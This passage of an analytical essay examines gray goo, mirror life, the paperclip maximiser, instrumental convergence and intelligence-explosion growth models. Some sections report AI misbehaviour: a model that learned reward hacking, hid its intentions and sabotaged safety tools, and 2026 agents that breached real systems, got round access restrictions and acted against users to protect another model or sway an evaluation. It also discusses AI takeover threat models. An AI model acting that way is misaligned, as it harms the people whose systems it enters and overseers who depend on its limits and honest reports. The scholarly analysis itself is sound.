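Other scientists thought that free-living nanomachines would fail even if someone wanted to build them. According to *The future of nanotechnology*, an August 2004 essay in Physics World, Drexler's designs probably break no physical law but are poorly suited to conditions at the nanoscale. Molecules constantly bombard every part of a rigid machine, making it shake and bend. Surfaces that touch also tend to stick. Cells use both effects. Their molecules drift until they bump into the right partners, and their proteins fold themselves into shape.

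bhauth (2023) made a longer version of this case in *grey goo is unlikely*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk. The post defined nanobots as microscopic self-replicating machines that work in a fundamentally different way from all life and are superior because of it. bhauth aimed the post partly at Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence could invent such machines.

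The argument rules out one design after another, including a machine that builds with diamond. Adding carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures takes molecules so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme, so the work has to happen in a high vacuum. A microscopic machine can't maintain that vacuum, because it must keep taking in material, and its pumps would leak and use too much energy. It also has no way to remove carbon from diamond at low temperature, so it is hard to see how a robot with a diamond shell could open up to reproduce.

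If the machine is instead filled with liquid, its parts won't clump together. Water is by far the best choice. To control reactions in water, the machine needs enzymes, which work by changing shape and move about violently at ordinary temperatures, so a rigid arm can't hold one precisely in place. Making enzymes requires ribosomes and amino acids. A machine with all of these would be a bacterium, and its mechanical arms would have no use except to build more arms.

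A commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked what was wrong with the diamond-building tools that researchers had already simulated on computers, which look nothing like enzymes. bhauth thought the point about vacuum had dealt with them. Another commenter complained that the post tests one change at a time, whereas a designer could make several changes that solve each other's problems. For example, electricity or a moving rod can carry power through the wall of a vacuum chamber without letting anything in. But one commenter also challenged Drexler's numbers. *Nanosystems* includes a mechanical computer that calculates by sliding rods, and the commenter worked out that heat alone would displace a rod by about 0.7 nanometres, roughly as much error as the design allows.

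bhauth's argument is strongest against a diamond machine that lives outdoors and competes with bacteria. "Too much energy", in the post, means too much to compete with ordinary life. A sealed factory doesn't have to compete with anything, and it can have thick walls and large pumps. That is the kind of machine Drexler was defending by 2004, so it could turn out to be feasible even if gray goo isn't.

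### What bacteria prove

Some commenters replied that gray goo already exists, because life consists of microscopic machinery that copies itself and has covered the planet. Others pointed out that bhauth's definition excludes life, which makes the example irrelevant to the post's narrow claim.

Bacteria prove that tiny machines can copy themselves quickly from common materials at ordinary temperatures and spread to almost every habitat. But gray goo would also have to digest nearly everything and outcompete whatever already lives there, and no bacterium has done that. Bacteria have limited diets, they often run short of iron, as bhauth noted, and viruses and predators kill them in large numbers. A bacterium that could eat everything would leave many descendants, so its absence after billions of years suggests that one is hard to make. Physics World goes further and advises readers to stop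 worrying about gray goo, because evolution has already optimised life for conditions at this scale.

Evolution, however, works in small steps, and each intermediate form has to survive, so it can reach only some designs. An organism that needed a thousand changes at once would never evolve, even if it could thrive once it existed.

### Mirror life

Mirror life would be an organism of that kind. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned against creating one. They argue that it could work as well as an ordinary bacterium, although evolution could never produce it. Some of them had hoped to make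 mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risks were serious.

They fear such a bacterium would have few enemies. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could spread like an invasive species, and the scientists "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They expect drugs and resistant crops would protect only a small part of what was at risk.

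This runaway replicator could do harm without turning the biosphere into copies of itself, so the heat limit that slowed Freitas's machines would hardly matter. Food is a more likely limit, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues accept that this is a disadvantage, but they judge that many environments, including the bodies of hosts, contain enough nutrients with no handedness. Their evidence about immunity comes from experiments on separate molecules, in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that normally alerts the immune system and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody can test whether a whole mirror organism would escape the immune system in the same way without building one.

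When a reader asked bhauth about mirror life, he replied that it has no new abilities and might merely be harder for immune systems to handle. He wasn't very worried and saw no scientific reason for the sudden fuss, though he also saw no real benefit in making it. His description is fair, but it also shows why mirror life is a more plausible danger than gray goo. A mirror bacterium doesn't have to be better engineered than its rivals if their defences don't work against it. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, cited a 1992 letter to *Science* and a 2010 *Wired* article that had already raised the worry in passing. Adamala and colleagues say that advances in key technologies made a full assessment more urgent.

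The charge is harder to make against them than against Joy, because they published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article and can name the missing steps. Writing for Think Global Health, two of them explain that scientists can't yet make mirror versions of all the necessary parts, and that nobody has made even an ordinary living bacterium entirely from nonliving parts. They estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away.

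Drexler's reassurance about incentives doesn't apply to mirror cells either. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, totalling nearly $4 million, for designing, building and "safely" deploying them. Researchers were curious about mirror cells and hoped to use them to make medicines. The two authors in Think Global Health believe all such work has now stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers called for nobody to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks aren't severe.

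Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), but keeping it that way was proving difficult. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long, and treating countermeasures as a limited fallback. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to draw up rules and red lines. ECOticias noted in its account of the board's advice that no widely accepted mechanism yet exists to turn the scientists' agreement into an enforceable ban.

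## The paperclip maximiser and the two claims inside it

In 2003, while Drexler and Smalley argued over whether anyone could build molecular machines, Bostrom wrote a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which he took it as likely that a superintelligence would build them. The paper discusses the paperclip maximiser in only two passages, three pages apart, and they make different claims.

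The paperclip maximiser combines a claim about goals with a claim about power. Bostrom thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and thought it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. The second claim is that if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake with the goal, the machine might start turning first the Earth and then growing parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

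A reader can accept either claim and reject the other, although people usually retell them as one story. A machine could have paperclips as its only goal and control nothing but a server. Gray goo, by contrast, could consume the biosphere without any intelligence.

Bostrom defended the claim about goals by arguing that an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If its top goal is X, coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, so it has no reason to change. Bostrom offered this mainly as reassurance that a superintelligence would stay friendly if it started out friendly. He applied the argument only to machines with one clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal at all.

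His claim about power depends on what the machine would invent. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology we can already foresee, including "mature molecular manufacturing". His footnote cites only Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. He expected this technology to produce space probes that copy themselves and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. He suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", because reaching human level looked like the harder part. He didn't estimate how long the factories would take to build, or mention ore, energy or heat.

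Freitas's work on gray goo, published three years earlier, gives some idea of what was missing. If processing a kilogram of the planet took one megajoule, about a twentieth of what steelmaking uses, processing the whole Earth would take 6×10³⁰ joules. Freitas's heat equation implies that a planet with its surface at the boiling point of water would take about half a million years to radiate that much away, whatever the source of the energy. Hotter machines or huge radiators in space would shorten this time. The delay would not save us, because everyone would die once the factories had covered the surface.

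The charge therefore applies to the claim about power. Bostrom warned readers that he had room only for "a cartoonish sketch", which explains the missing steps. But the steps still matter because he was making forecasts. He called it "plausible" that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and "likely" that it would quickly develop the technologies on his list. The claim about goals doesn't need these steps because it is only a claim about what is possible.

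Bostrom took molecular manufacturing seriously enough to base advice on it. He argued that people might use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and that a superintelligence could help protect us. He concluded that it seemed safest to build superintelligence first, "with great care, as soon as possible".

### Who thought of the paperclips, and what they were meant to teach

Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned a hostile intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" on the Extropians mailing list, where Finney and Bradbury had argued about gray goo. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany that began on 28 July, but he must have written it earlier, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. His paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody with the example. Yudkowsky said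 in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he had described it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also used the example to teach different lessons. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case in which people try to give an AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks random to us. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a site for AI safety research, uses a new name to make this clearer. In this version, the machine fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips, although nobody asked for paperclips. Researchers call Bostrom's kind of mistake outer misalignment and Yudkowsky's inner misalignment.

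Better instructions might prevent the first mistake, but they wouldn't be enough to prevent the second. There is some experimental evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat for reward. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained or told it to do. This behaviour is still a long way from a fixed desire for squiggles.

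### Could something so clever care only about paperclips?

Many people feel that a truly intelligent machine would see that making paperclips doesn't justify destroying a planet. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) turn this feeling into an argument about logic. They reduce the case for an AI catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

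Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The premise about losing control requires general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. An argument that switches meanings is invalid, so they test the argument using each meaning throughout.

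If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to do what people do, and people sometimes question and change their goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide to stop.

It is hard to see why a paperclip maximiser with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but takes no account of anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to recognise that electricity, money and its opponent's health affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can recognise all this would never ask whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction they find arbitrary.

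Müller and Cannon also consider two ways of repairing the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to reflect on. But then human extinction is bad only by our own standards, and people who warn about AI rarely say they mean this. The second is to suppose that the machine knows what is right and doesn't care. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it would need a separate defence.

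Two months later the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal. But it would need a standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

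He allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser complies, the stronger AI will give it a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström answers the complaint about an arbitrary line by distinguishing between considering a thought and believing it. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese but would reject it. If "better" means "more games of Go won", it would also reject the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins.

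This answer fails if there is a moral standard that every sufficiently intelligent mind must follow. That would require that objective moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he admits that part of his argument is circular because it assumes an AI with a stable final goal. He points out that even a moral superintelligence might not spare us. If pleasure were all that mattered, the machine would have reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

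Häggström is more convincing about what is possible. A machine could be both brilliant and devoted to paperclips unless all three of those conditions hold. Müller and Cannon's point is a stronger objection to a forecast than to a claim about what is possible, because an AI that learns from human writing may also learn the human habit of questioning one's goals. Neither paper discusses how the machine would get the power to remake the Earth.

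More recently, philosophers have questioned the idea, which both Bostrom and Häggström rely on, that a rational agent protects its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent irrational, because rationality requires taking the means only to goals the agent still has. This seems right about rationality in general, but the argument is weaker when applied to a machine built to choose whichever action it expects to yield the most paperclips. Such a machine would still have its goal when it compared keeping it with dropping it, and it would expect dropping it to yield fewer paperclips.

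### From a strange goal to a dangerous one

An AI with a fixed, pointless goal might still be harmless. The usual reason for expecting harm is instrumental convergence, the idea that the AI would seek resources and survival whatever its goal. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a LessWrong post from October 2026, Arepo argues that forecasts of AI takeover rely on this idea far more than they should. Arepo thinks the idea is so poorly defined that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction, and that predictions of this kind, made before there was any evidence, have a very poor record. Even on the most generous reading, Arepo finds it a bad guide to what AI systems do. The post also criticises how people have applied the idea to recent events, including an attack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert, worries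 that the idea helps to justify warlike and nationalistic attitudes and would replace it with something more grounded.

"Incoherent" is too strong for one version of the idea, that more money, energy and time would help with most plans. That claim is nearly always true, but it doesn't follow that a particular AI will try to seize everything. Whether it does so depends on how much it wants, the downsides of taking more, and whether it plans in this way at all.

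In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow had already used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to examine the step from one claim to the other. He was challenging Bostrom's statement in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), he found some "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought Bostrom's conclusion was vastly overstated.

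The AI Frontiers essay also objects that language models, which learn largely by imitating people, don't behave like maximisers in practice. It cites a later version of the story, in which an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. Because the AI can never be quite certain of its count, it turns the solar system into equipment for checking. The essay says it is hard to imagine a language model doing this. It also warns that newer models go through a second stage of training, which rewards correct answers instead of imitation and might make them less like people. That stage has become much more important since the essay appeared in May 2025.

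### An AI that is afraid of its own successor

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepted most of the paperclip story in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) but asked whether the AI would go through with a takeover. He is also one of the few people to have described the downsides of a takeover for the AI.

He starts with an economy in which nobody trades and the strong take what they want from the weak. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. The AI starts with no resources, but if it is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

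Gans then drops some of these assumptions. Paperclips need certain metals and equipment, so most of the world's resources would be useless to a paperclip maker. The AI has to invest in ways to use other materials, and it stops when one more unit of investment brings in less than one more unit of resources. It might stop before it has learned to use everything.

Strength costs something too. If the AI raises its strength to y, it can take everything held by people weaker than y, and it keeps

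F(y) − c(y).

Here F(y) is the total resources those people hold, and c(y) is the resources the AI needs to use to become that strong. The AI goes on as long as the next person's resources exceed those needed to gain the extra strength to take them. Suppose resources are spread evenly, so that F(y) = y, and c(y) = ky². The AI then does best by taking everything if k is 0.4, but by stopping halfway if k is 1, because after that each gain in strength uses more resources than it brings in.

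The AI must also use resources it has already taken for each increase in strength. Since it starts with none, its first step must require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain this step by having the AI persuade people or trade services with them.

Bostrom in effect claims that gaining more power takes few resources, however powerful the AI already is. Gans doesn't estimate how many resources are needed, but his model shows that a takeover could stall partway even if the AI is trying to take everything.

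Gans's main argument assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. On these assumptions, the paperclip AI has the same control problem as the humans who built it. Gans defines a control problem as arising when a new AI's interests differ from those of whoever switches it on, it wants more than they and everyone weaker hold, and it is stronger than they are.

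An AI built to gather power meets all three conditions. It would spend everything, including whatever the paperclip AI owned, on becoming more powerful, and would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the power-gatherer on. It will use research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it, and they won't build a power-gatherer for the same reason that it won't switch one on. The paperclip AI has to trade for its steel, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

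One objection is that the paperclip AI could build a specialist whose goal is to gather power and hand over what it gains. Gans replies that this specialist could never be sure its job was done. Being switched off is irreversible, so it would keep itself running and go on gathering power in case it was needed.

Gans's argument doesn't cover an AI that could improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. Such an AI would need no specialist, so the catastrophe would again be possible. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this.

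The paperclip AI could also get round the problem by copying itself. Bostrom noted in a 2003 paper that software is easy to copy wherever there is hardware to run it. A copy would also want paperclips, so the original would have much less to fear from it than from a specialist in power, and a million copies working together could be far stronger than one. Gans's model leaves this out because it doesn't allow agents to join forces.

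Still, the argument exposes a tension in the story. If aligning a more intelligent machine is so hard that humans are bound to fail, an AI slightly more intelligent than we are should hesitate to build its successor. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay, made a similar argument in 2024. But an AI that hesitates may go ahead if it expects a rival to do so first, which is why people who think AI is dangerous have built it.

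### What agents did in 2026

Real AI agents now provide some evidence about both of Bostrom's claims. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has disclosed similar cases, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that both companies' models had reached real systems during safety testing.

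Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and Claude was online. It was also running without its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

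The false instructions don't fully excuse the attack. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

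A later Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers more ordinary work. It describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Claude also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and found that they had minimal real-world impact.

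These incidents support a modest form of instrumental convergence. Agents sometimes got around a restriction to finish a task, even without a strange goal. But breaking into systems was part of the task in the cybersecurity tests, so those four cases don't show an agent working out for itself that hacking would be useful. The October cases are better evidence, because some of the agents got around limits to reach ordinary information.

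The incidents offer much less support for the idea of an AI that defends a fixed goal against its makers. In the four cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop. Each acted alone, and none tried to hide what it had done. Simulated tests have produced behaviour closer to Bostrom's story. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic describes models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

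None of this tests the claim about physical power. The agents acted on computers that people had built, connected and kept supplied with electricity. An agent with access to such computers could do great damage, since they also run factories and power stations. A hacker who breaks into a steelworks may be able to shut it down, but a paperclip maximiser would need to keep it running and would need many more steelworks.

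## The machine that improves itself, and the models of when improvement speeds up

Bostrom's suggestion that AI might pass from human level to superintelligence in days rests on an argument the British statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than we can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote.

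His premises don't support "unquestionably", because they imply only that the machine could design a better one, not that each improvement would be as large or come as quickly as the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, which designs one 25% more capable, then 12.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series builds a better one, yet none becomes 2.4 times as capable as the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also concludes, from economic models, that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds the process back.

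Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person, and suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't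 have designed a computer.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the argument in the form of an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. People supply the effort at first, but a machine that works on itself supplies more as it improves.

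The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) showed that if recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together, and the machine keeps improving without an explosion, eventually gaining about the same amount every year. Benthall thought rising recalcitrance quite plausible, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest.

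Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom based this case on past progress in hardware and software, which he took to mean that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. In the resulting model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

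Thorstad objects that faster hardware doesn't make a computer proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best steady, linear gains. He invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially.

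One good candidate now is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. But the computing power used for training was also growing exponentially, and the paper uses an estimate that better software accounts for only 46% of the growth in task length. The trend meets Thorstad's challenge, but it doesn't show that a machine could keep up the pace by improving its own software.

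A trend that fits the past does not have to continue. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Benthall's second argument was about prediction, which he considered essential to intelligence. A machine can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. The only intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions is to learn from data, which have to come from the outside world. A program that only rewrites itself must therefore run out of improvements.

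That is true, but it doesn't establish when. Ricón's distinction between limits in principle and limits in practice weakens the sceptic's case here, because a program could improve enormously before it reached a distant limit. Benthall doesn't estimate how far away the limit is, and he says his argument isn't decisive.

### The growth condition

Economists have a more precise version of Bostrom's equation, adapted from a model of technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant,

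dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ.

The left side is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41%, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, the same effort would always produce the same percentage improvement. The larger β is, the more effort each further 1% improvement takes.

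While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and we can put A in its place:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · A^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software gets better. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must stop applying before then. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half years if the first takes one. If λ and β are equal, the doublings come at regular intervals.

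Bostrom's equation fits into this scheme. With λ at 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to a β of 1, and recalcitrance that rises in step with intelligence corresponds to a β of 2. The version that reaches infinity in 18 months corresponds to a β close to zero, the value at which ideas don't get harder to find.

New ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. Thorstad points out that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Better anglers don't change that, so artificial researchers will face the same problem.

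This is a good reason to think that β is above zero, but an explosion is still possible if λ is larger. Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise. He gives ideas getting harder to find as one of five reasons for doubt, along with bottlenecks, physical limits, the weak link between hardware and intelligence, and the general rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He means them together to put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion.

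### What past research says about λ and β

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than λ or β, which nobody can observe directly. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. A ratio above 1 satisfies the growth condition.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued that AI could speed up its own progress on existing hardware, and Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4. He also lists 0.83 for computer chess. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill reported central estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, with wide margins of error.

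Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. To measure research effort on language models, they counted papers about language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that contributed heavily to one important component of today's language models. They also point out that economists designed the model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, that number might grow a thousandfold in a few years.

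Another difficulty is that these estimates mostly describe the effect of having more researchers, whereas Good's argument was about better ones. Ho and Whitfill write that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one researcher with twice their intelligence would replace.

Yudkowsky's defence of the explosion concentrates on this point. In 2008 he wrote that, past a critical point, self-improvement "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less", a line that Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes as typical of the view. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks how much a mind gains by working on its own ability to think. Human evolution is one of his main pieces of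 evidence. Our brains are only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, but we can do vastly more, and he saw no sign that later gains took much more natural selection than earlier ones. This suggests that small improvements in a mind can matter a great deal. We can infer less from it about λ and β, because the loop in Good's argument requires a designer that gets better at designing as minds improve, and natural selection doesn't get better as brains improve.

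### Computing power as a bottleneck

Eth and Davidson's scenario avoids much of the charge by assuming that all the improvement comes from better software on existing machines, so the AI doesn't need new mines, chip factories or power stations. (Growth in factories is a separate, slower loop.) But AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which take computing power. If the supply of computing power stays fixed, a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

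Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula that combines two inputs:

research output = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is computing power and L is labour. Both start at 1, so output does too. The number ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For example, if ρ is −0.5, output approaches 0.5^(−2), or 4, so an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make progress at most four times faster.

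| ρ | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

A fixed ceiling also changes the growth condition, because once research output stops rising, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress slows again. A spurt could still matter a great deal, since at 32 times today's speed, ten years of progress would take less than four months.

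Most measurements of ρ come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the economist Tom Davidson, gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed-up of about 2 to 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had cited a figure of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about 6 times. They concluded that such a strong bottleneck would end a software explosion early.

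Davidson thinks these figures exaggerate the problem. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. The studies also measured the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. He cites a small survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median guess was six times. Manufacturers that have time to reorganise usually find ways round a shortage, and fast-thinking machines might reorganise a laboratory in days.

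Davidson's most interesting argument is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly fixed supply of experiments grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and those grow along with the models. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments were possible at that scale, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because companies were also hiring many more researchers over that decade, which may have made up for having fewer experiments.

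Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because, after talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. That makes the formula less of an independent check, since he chose ρ partly by his intuition about the answer. He calls the piece a rough research note. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, in which better software has the same effect within a year as a hundred-thousandfold increase in training computing.

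The greatest possible speed-up also depends on the 0.5 in the formula, which reflects an assumption that labour and computing power now contribute equally to research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies goes on computing. With a weight of two-thirds on K, the greatest speed-up for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 times to under 8. A smaller weight would raise it just as sharply.

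### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the behaviour of AI companies to see whether computing and researchers can replace each other fairly easily. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests the two can be substituted, whereas little change in the mix suggests they can't.

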